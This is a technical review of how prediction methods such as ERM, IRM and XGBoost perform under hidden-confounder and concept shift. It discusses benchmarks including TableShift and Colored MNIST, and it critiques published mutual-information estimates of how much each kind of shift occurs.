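Among the decoders that fit, the method chooses the one whose most uneven row is as even as possible. Here, it would estimate that the map marks a town in 18 per cent of regions without large towns, instead of 10. The encoder would then place every low-trust region in the group without large towns, and no reweighting could move any of them out. The prediction for low-trust regions in the target would therefore remain 0.35 instead of the correct 0.55.

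Prashant and colleagues argue that η approaches 1 when there are many informative covariates. This is plausible, but such covariates typically also reveal the confounder for most individual cases. Concept shift then largely disappears, as it did in the linear model without covariate noise, and a flexible ERM model needs less correction.

On synthetic data that met its assumptions, the method was correct in about 90 per cent of test cases, compared with 48 per cent for ERM. The confounder had three values, whose shares changed from 15, 35 and 50 per cent in the training data to 70, 20 and 10 per cent in the test data. IRM, V-REx and Group DRO scored between 46 and 53 per cent, even though their training used the true confounder values. A single predictor is especially unsuitable for this simulation because the relation between inputs and outcome differed sharply between confounder values.

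Every confounder value that occurs in the target must also occur in training. Otherwise, no expert has learned from such cases, and there is no source share to reweight. Another version of the method uses several training datasets instead of a proxy. Only one of those datasets needs outcomes, but it must contain every confounder value found in the target.

Tabellini's regions, split by urbanisation, do not meet this requirement if the confounder includes urbanisation itself, because the rural and urban ranges do not overlap. The running example meets it formally, because a normal variable can take any value. But H is more than 3 units from zero in only 0.3 per cent of source cases, compared with 32 per cent of target cases, so an expert for such values would have little source data to learn from.

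Reddy and colleagues point out that a linear regression with environment statistics can work without this overlap and with a continuous confounder. In the Simpson example, for instance, the regression with environment means predicted correctly at a mean of 6 after training on means between −3 and 3. But it succeeded only because the equations were linear and stayed the same outside the training range, which the training data could not confirm.

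## What real data show

Nobody observes the hidden confounder in real data, so studies can only compare how well predictors perform in a new environment. Methods designed for hidden confounding have beaten ERM on several small datasets. But in larger comparisons, ERM has often matched or beaten other methods, and it has done best when given both covariates that cause the outcome and covariates that do not.

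### Tests of the subspace method

Dharmakeerthi and colleagues tried their method on four datasets. The method restricts the predictor to a few directions of the covariates and applies a penalty of strength η to directions whose second moments differ between source and target.

| Outcome | Source | Target | Covariates | Directions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per head of European regions | Rural regions | Urban regions | 5 | 3 |
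| Area burned by forest fires in north-east Portugal | September to May | June to August | 7 | 5 |
| Hourly bicycle hire in Washington, D.C., on workdays | Spring | Autumn | 6 | 5 |
| Quality of wine | White | Red | 11 | 7 |

In the European data, a stronger penalty improved predictions for urban regions. When only one direction was allowed, the weight on institutions grew as η rose from almost zero to 100. Tabellini's work suggested that this covariate would be stable, but nothing in the method singled it out beforehand.

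The method itself needs no target outcomes, but the researchers used those from about 20 per cent of the urban regions to choose its settings. That is at most 13 regions, because the whole dataset has 69.

The improvement may also have a simpler cause. Urbanisation is one of the five inputs but hardly varies in the source, so ERM can estimate its coefficient only roughly. If the coefficient is off by one unit, the prediction for a region at 15 per cent is off by 15. Giving urbanisation less weight reduces this error whether or not there is a hidden confounder.

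For the other three datasets, the researchers chose the settings by rules of thumb, without using target outcomes. They pooled the covariates from both environments and kept enough principal components, the directions of greatest variation, to explain about 90 per cent of the variance. They set the ridge penalty to about a tenth of ERM's source risk divided by the squared length of ERM's coefficient vector, and scaled η to balance the stability term against the rest of the objective.

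With these settings, the method beat ERM on all three datasets. On wine it beat ERM at every setting tried, but on forest fires and bicycle hire some settings brought no improvement. Raising η increased the source risk and usually narrowed the gap between source and target risk. The target risk therefore tended to fall and then rise, most clearly for forest fires and wine.

Less confounding is only one possible reason for these gains. On wine, even the weakest stability penalties beat ERM, so the ridge penalty and the smaller number of directions probably account for part of the improvement. Tasters may also look for different things in red and white wine, in which case the mechanism itself differs between the two. In the bicycle data, the hour of the day enters a linear formula as a number from 0 to 23, but demand does not rise steadily from midnight to midnight, so the poor fit could matter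 as much as any hidden variable.

### Tests with unfamiliar shifts

Kostin and colleagues used gene-expression data to test their advice about directions in which the training environments never shifted. They set up 28 problems of predicting one gene's activity from that of others, and varied the share of test data from unseen environments. As this share grew, existing robust methods fell further short of the best achievable performance, and a predictor that allowed for shifts in the unseen directions did better than these methods.

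This supports their theory for shifts that act only on the covariates, but not for shifts in the hidden confounder itself.

The largest reported advantage over ERM comes from Colored MNIST, a benchmark of artificially coloured digits. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's predictor, which minimises the worst-case error over the target rules that remain possible, correctly classified 76 per cent of the test images, compared with about 10 per cent for ERM and several other methods.

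The usual version of this benchmark resembles the digit test of Ahuja and colleagues, except that the colour depends on the label itself. A model that used only colour would classify 10 per cent of the test images correctly, and one that used only shape would classify 75 per cent correctly. The new method therefore seems to have hardly used colour.

Like the earlier test, this one is a poor measure of how much harm a confounder shift alone would do. The same method helped far less on PACS, the benchmark of photographs and artworks.

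*OoD Bench* (2022) found this kind of contrast across a wider set of benchmarks. It distinguishes shifts that bring in new features, such as a new drawing style, from shifts that change the correlation between existing features and the label. Algorithms that did well on benchmarks dominated by one kind of shift had limited success on benchmarks dominated by the other. A high score on Colored MNIST is therefore weak evidence of how well an algorithm will do on PACS, and neither score is much evidence of how well it will do on hospital records.

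### Causal covariates or all covariates

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether a model that uses only the causes of the outcome loses less accuracy in a new environment, as it should if a stable mechanism were enough for stable predictions. They used 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains, such as regions or groups of people.

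For each task, they listed as causal only the covariates they most strongly believed to influence the outcome. A longer list added "arguably causal" covariates, whose influence was plausible but less certain. They then compared models trained on each list with models trained on all available covariates.

The models that used all covariates were more accurate in the new domains than the causal models, and their accuracy dropped no more in the move. The second result is more surprising, because even theorists who expect causal models to be less accurate on average would expect their accuracy to drop less in new domains.

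Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theory, because its assumptions are unlikely to hold in these data. The minimax argument requires that the causes left out of the model keep the same distribution, and a conservative list leaves out many causes.

Hidden confounding is one way for this to go wrong, but it isn't the only one. Suppose two independent covariates, X₁ and X₂, both cause the outcome:

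Y = X₁ + X₂ + ε,

with noise of variance 1. A cautious researcher is sure only about X₁ and lists it alone. If the variance of X₂ rises from 1 to 4 in the new environment, the risk of the model with X₁ rises from 2 to 5, while the risk of the model with both stays at 1. The model with all covariates is more accurate and steadier, and nothing confounds X₁ with the outcome.

### ERM against methods designed for new environments

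Reddy and colleagues used the same three lists of covariates to compare methods on eight datasets from TableShift, a collection of tabular prediction tasks with built-in shifts. The tasks include predicting hospital readmission, diabetes, income and the receipt of food stamps. The average accuracies below, in per cent, come from the slides for the 2026 conference version, *When Shifts Happen*. The slides give the lead researcher's surname as Abbavaram.

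| Method | Source, all covariates | Target, causal covariates | Target, all covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (ERM with boosted decision trees) | 85.2 | 69.9 | 77.0 |
| Neural network trained by ERM | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 78.4 | 69.6 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 71.2 | 61.2 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 59.7 | 56.6 | 63.1 |

Every method did better in the target with all covariates than with only the causal ones. The extra covariates raised XGBoost's accuracy by about 4 points in the source and 7 in the target, so its drop in accuracy from source to target shrank from 11.3 points to 8.2.

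XGBoost's 12-point lead over IRM in the target cannot be attributed to the training objective alone, because XGBoost uses decision trees and the other methods in this comparison train neural networks. Among the neural networks, ERM led Group DRO by only 1 point, but it led IRM by 8.4 points and was also far ahead of one other method.

These figures are also averages over five random choices of settings for each method and dataset, which favours methods that work tolerably at any setting. On five of the datasets, the researchers also selected settings by accuracy on held-out source data. With those settings, ERM's neural network reached 80.9 per cent in the target, Group DRO 79.6 and IRM 65.5. The order did not change, although ERM's network now lost less than 3 points between source and target.

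Detailed results in the 2025 preprint suggest that IRM still performed poorly after tuning because it gave every case in a run the same answer. On diabetes, its source accuracy over five runs averaged 42.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 36.5. This is what would result if two runs gave everyone the common answer, which is right for 87 per cent of people, and three gave everyone the rare one. The same split also reproduces the target average of 43.5 per cent and standard deviation of 31.9. On food stamps, income and unemployment, IRM's accuracy did not vary between runs, as expected if every run gave every case the same answer.

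IRM's formal solution in the running example was also a constant, and it may be one here too. But too strong a penalty or too little training can also produce a constant prediction, so IRM's low score is weak evidence about how useful invariance is in these datasets.

A summary on the site Paper Notes gives lower target accuracies for the published version of the paper by Reddy and colleagues. With all covariates, XGBoost reaches 72.9 per cent and IRM 62.8, which cuts XGBoost's lead from 12 points to about 10. By this account, XGBoost does almost as well with only the arguably causal covariates (72.8 per cent), so most of the benefit came from covariates that may well be causes.

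None of these accuracies shows how much of the error is avoidable. Measuring that in real data requires comparing the model with one trained on target outcomes. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues made this comparison for their four datasets, but the average drop in accuracy on TableShift doesn't show how much a better method could recover.

### How much the prediction rule changes

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, found that concept shift, a change in the distribution of Y given X, was the most prevalent kind of shift among the natural shifts they studied in tabular data. They argue that benchmarks have implicitly focused on covariate shift, and that findings about which algorithms work can fail to hold under concept shift.

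The 2025 preprint by Reddy and colleagues seems to support this strongly. It measures each shift in bits, as mutual information with the environment E. Concept shift, for example, is the information that the environment adds about the outcome once the covariates are known. The estimates of concept shift were about 2 bits for seven of the eight datasets, many times the estimates for the other shifts.

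Those seven figures cannot be right. The outcome in each task has two possible values, so the environment can provide at most 1 bit of information about it. Sampling error doesn't explain this, because the estimates varied by only a few thousandths between random subsets of 40,000 cases.

The other three estimates allow a rough correction. The covariates and outcome together carry a fixed amount of information about the environment, and the total is the same whichever one counts first:

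covariate shift + concept shift = label shift + conditional covariate shift,

where the last term is the information that X carries about the environment once Y is known. Solving for concept shift gives the final column.

| Dataset | Covariate shift | Label shift | Conditional covariate shift | Concept shift, as estimated | Concept shift, from the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.097 | 0.068 | 0.107 | 2.032 | 0.078 |
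| Food stamps | 0.108 | 0.030 | 0.126 | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | 0.147 | 0.075 | 0.168 | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Public health coverage | 0.222 | 0.412 | 0.231 | 1.945 | 0.421 |
| Unemployment | 0.114 | 0.019 | 0.117 | 2.010 | 0.022 |
| Diabetes | 0.022 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Hypertension | 0.037 | 0.183 | 0.090 | 1.883 | 0.236 |
| ASSISTments (pupils' answers) | 0.306 | 0.260 | 0.293 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

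On these figures, concept shift is larger than covariate shift in three datasets and smaller in five. The correction is only as accurate as the three estimates it uses, which come from the same software, a library called npeet. The code that Reddy and colleagues released with the published version still uses this library. Its main estimators are for continuous variables, which may be why they fail for outcomes and environments with only a few values.

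Even accurate figures would not show which shift does more harm, because a large covariate shift does no harm if the model is correct in the new region, and a small concept shift can do serious harm if it occurs where most target cases lie. The claim that changes in Y given X dominate in practice therefore rests mainly on the work of Liu and colleagues. It is plausible for tabular data, but the mutual-information estimates add little support.

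### Whether hidden confounding explains the results

Reddy and colleagues attribute both the success of ERM and the value of non-causal covariates to hidden confounding. When the confounder shifts, no single rule is best in every environment, so methods that look for one can't find it. Covariates that don't cause the outcome can still help because they carry information about the confounder. Both arguments are consistent with the earlier results for IRM and proxies in the linear model.

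Their evidence that this happens in TableShift is weaker. They note that the distributions of X, Y, Y given X and X given Y all change in all eight datasets, as they do when a confounder shifts. But all four can also change without any hidden confounder, for example if a state has different eligibility rules for food stamps and an older population. The preprint reports that every estimate differs significantly from zero, but with so many cases, a small upward bias would be enough to produce that result.

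The preprint also lists possible hidden confounders for each dataset, which the researchers got by asking the language model GPT-4o. Their prompt did not include the option of answering that there were none. For food stamps, the list includes local economic conditions, which fit the linear model well because they could affect both a household's income and its need for help. It also includes state assistance policies, but these are partly the rule that produces the outcome, so a new policy may change the mechanism rather than shift a confounder.

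A direct test would be to record a suspected confounder H and check whether the distribution of Y given X and H is the same in every environment. The closest evidence so far comes from Liu and colleagues, who suggest that collecting covariates that stabilise the distribution of Y given the covariates improves accuracy in new environments. We would expect this if the missing covariates were confounders, but also if they caused Y without affecting the other covariates, like X₂ in the two-cause example.

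The theoretical explanation has not changed between versions. The trust example contradicts the theorem, but the conference slides still state it as an equality and support it with inequalities. The exact relation has one more term, which is the information the features carry about the environment minus the information they carry about the environment once the outcome is known. In the trust example, this term is 0.026 bits. For the full covariates in the eight datasets, it is between −0.053 and 0.013 by the preprint's estimates. Omitting it may therefore do little harm in these data, though the theorem is still false in general.

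ERM may also succeed because most covariates in tabular data are causes of the outcome. According to the preprint, the covariates cause the outcome in 11 of 16 benchmark datasets, and only a minority are effects of the outcome in the other five. To test this explanation, Reddy and colleagues simulated data with 50 covariates and varied how many were causes and how many were effects. ERM-based methods remained competitive across the range, although no method was best everywhere. Causal direction alone therefore doesn't seem to explain ERM's success.

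Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, trace it instead to the degree of shift among the training environments. The running example shows how this could work even with a hidden confounder. With half the training cases at λ = 1 and half at λ = 9, pooled ERM had a risk of 6.56 in a new environment with λ = 25. If the second half has λ = 99 instead, the slope is 2.96 and the risk falls to 4.88, so close to the minimum of 4.85 that a penalty for unequal risks could hardly improve on it.

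The benefit depends on the next environment shifting in the same way. In the target where X varies more for reasons unrelated to H, the slope of 2.96 has a risk of about 36, compared with 11 for ERM trained on the original source alone. Diverse training data can thus make ERM look robust in a benchmark whose test environment resembles the training environments, but ERM can still perform poorly in environments that shift differently.

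XGBoost beat a neural network even though both minimised average error, and neither hidden confounding nor diverse training data explains the difference. XGBoost builds its prediction by adding many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that remain. The same four researchers and a fifth argue in *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026) that this process implicitly sorts cases into groups that are robust to shifts in the confounder, then predicts well within each group. They also list explanations from earlier work, including lower variance, better handling of missing variables and better feature selection.

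The idea resembles the mixture of experts, except that the groups emerge from the training errors instead of from a proxy. But the trees can split cases only on recorded inputs. In the trust example, the only possible split is between high and low trust, and within each group the probability of prosperity still depends on how many regions had large towns. Boosting cannot recover a confounder that left no trace in the inputs, but it can exploit proxies among them, which fits the finding that XGBoost gained more in the target from extra covariates than any other method in the table.

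### Estimating a language model's error in a new environment

Hidden variables also bias estimates of how well a model will do, and Lin and colleagues bound this bias for language models. In the trust example, suppose an analyst trains a rule where three quarters of regions had large towns and uses it where only a quarter did. The best rule in training is to call every region prosperous, which is wrong 26 per cent of the time. High trust is rarer in the new environment, so the analyst reweights the training cases to match and estimates an error rate of 34 per cent, but the true rate is 54 per cent.

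The missing 20 percentage points are the omitted-variable bias, which is the product of the three quantities in Lin and colleagues' bound, each measured in the training environment. Knowing whether a region had large towns changes the expected error by a root mean square of 0.19 and the correct weight by 1.03, and the correlation between the two changes is 1. The product of all three is 0.20, so an analyst who knew them would get an exact bound. An analyst who thought the hidden variable was only half as important for the error would get a bound of 0.10 and conclude that the error rate could not exceed 44 per cent.

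Retraining on the reweighted data would not change the rule either, although following the poll would be wrong only 35 per cent of the time in the new environment.
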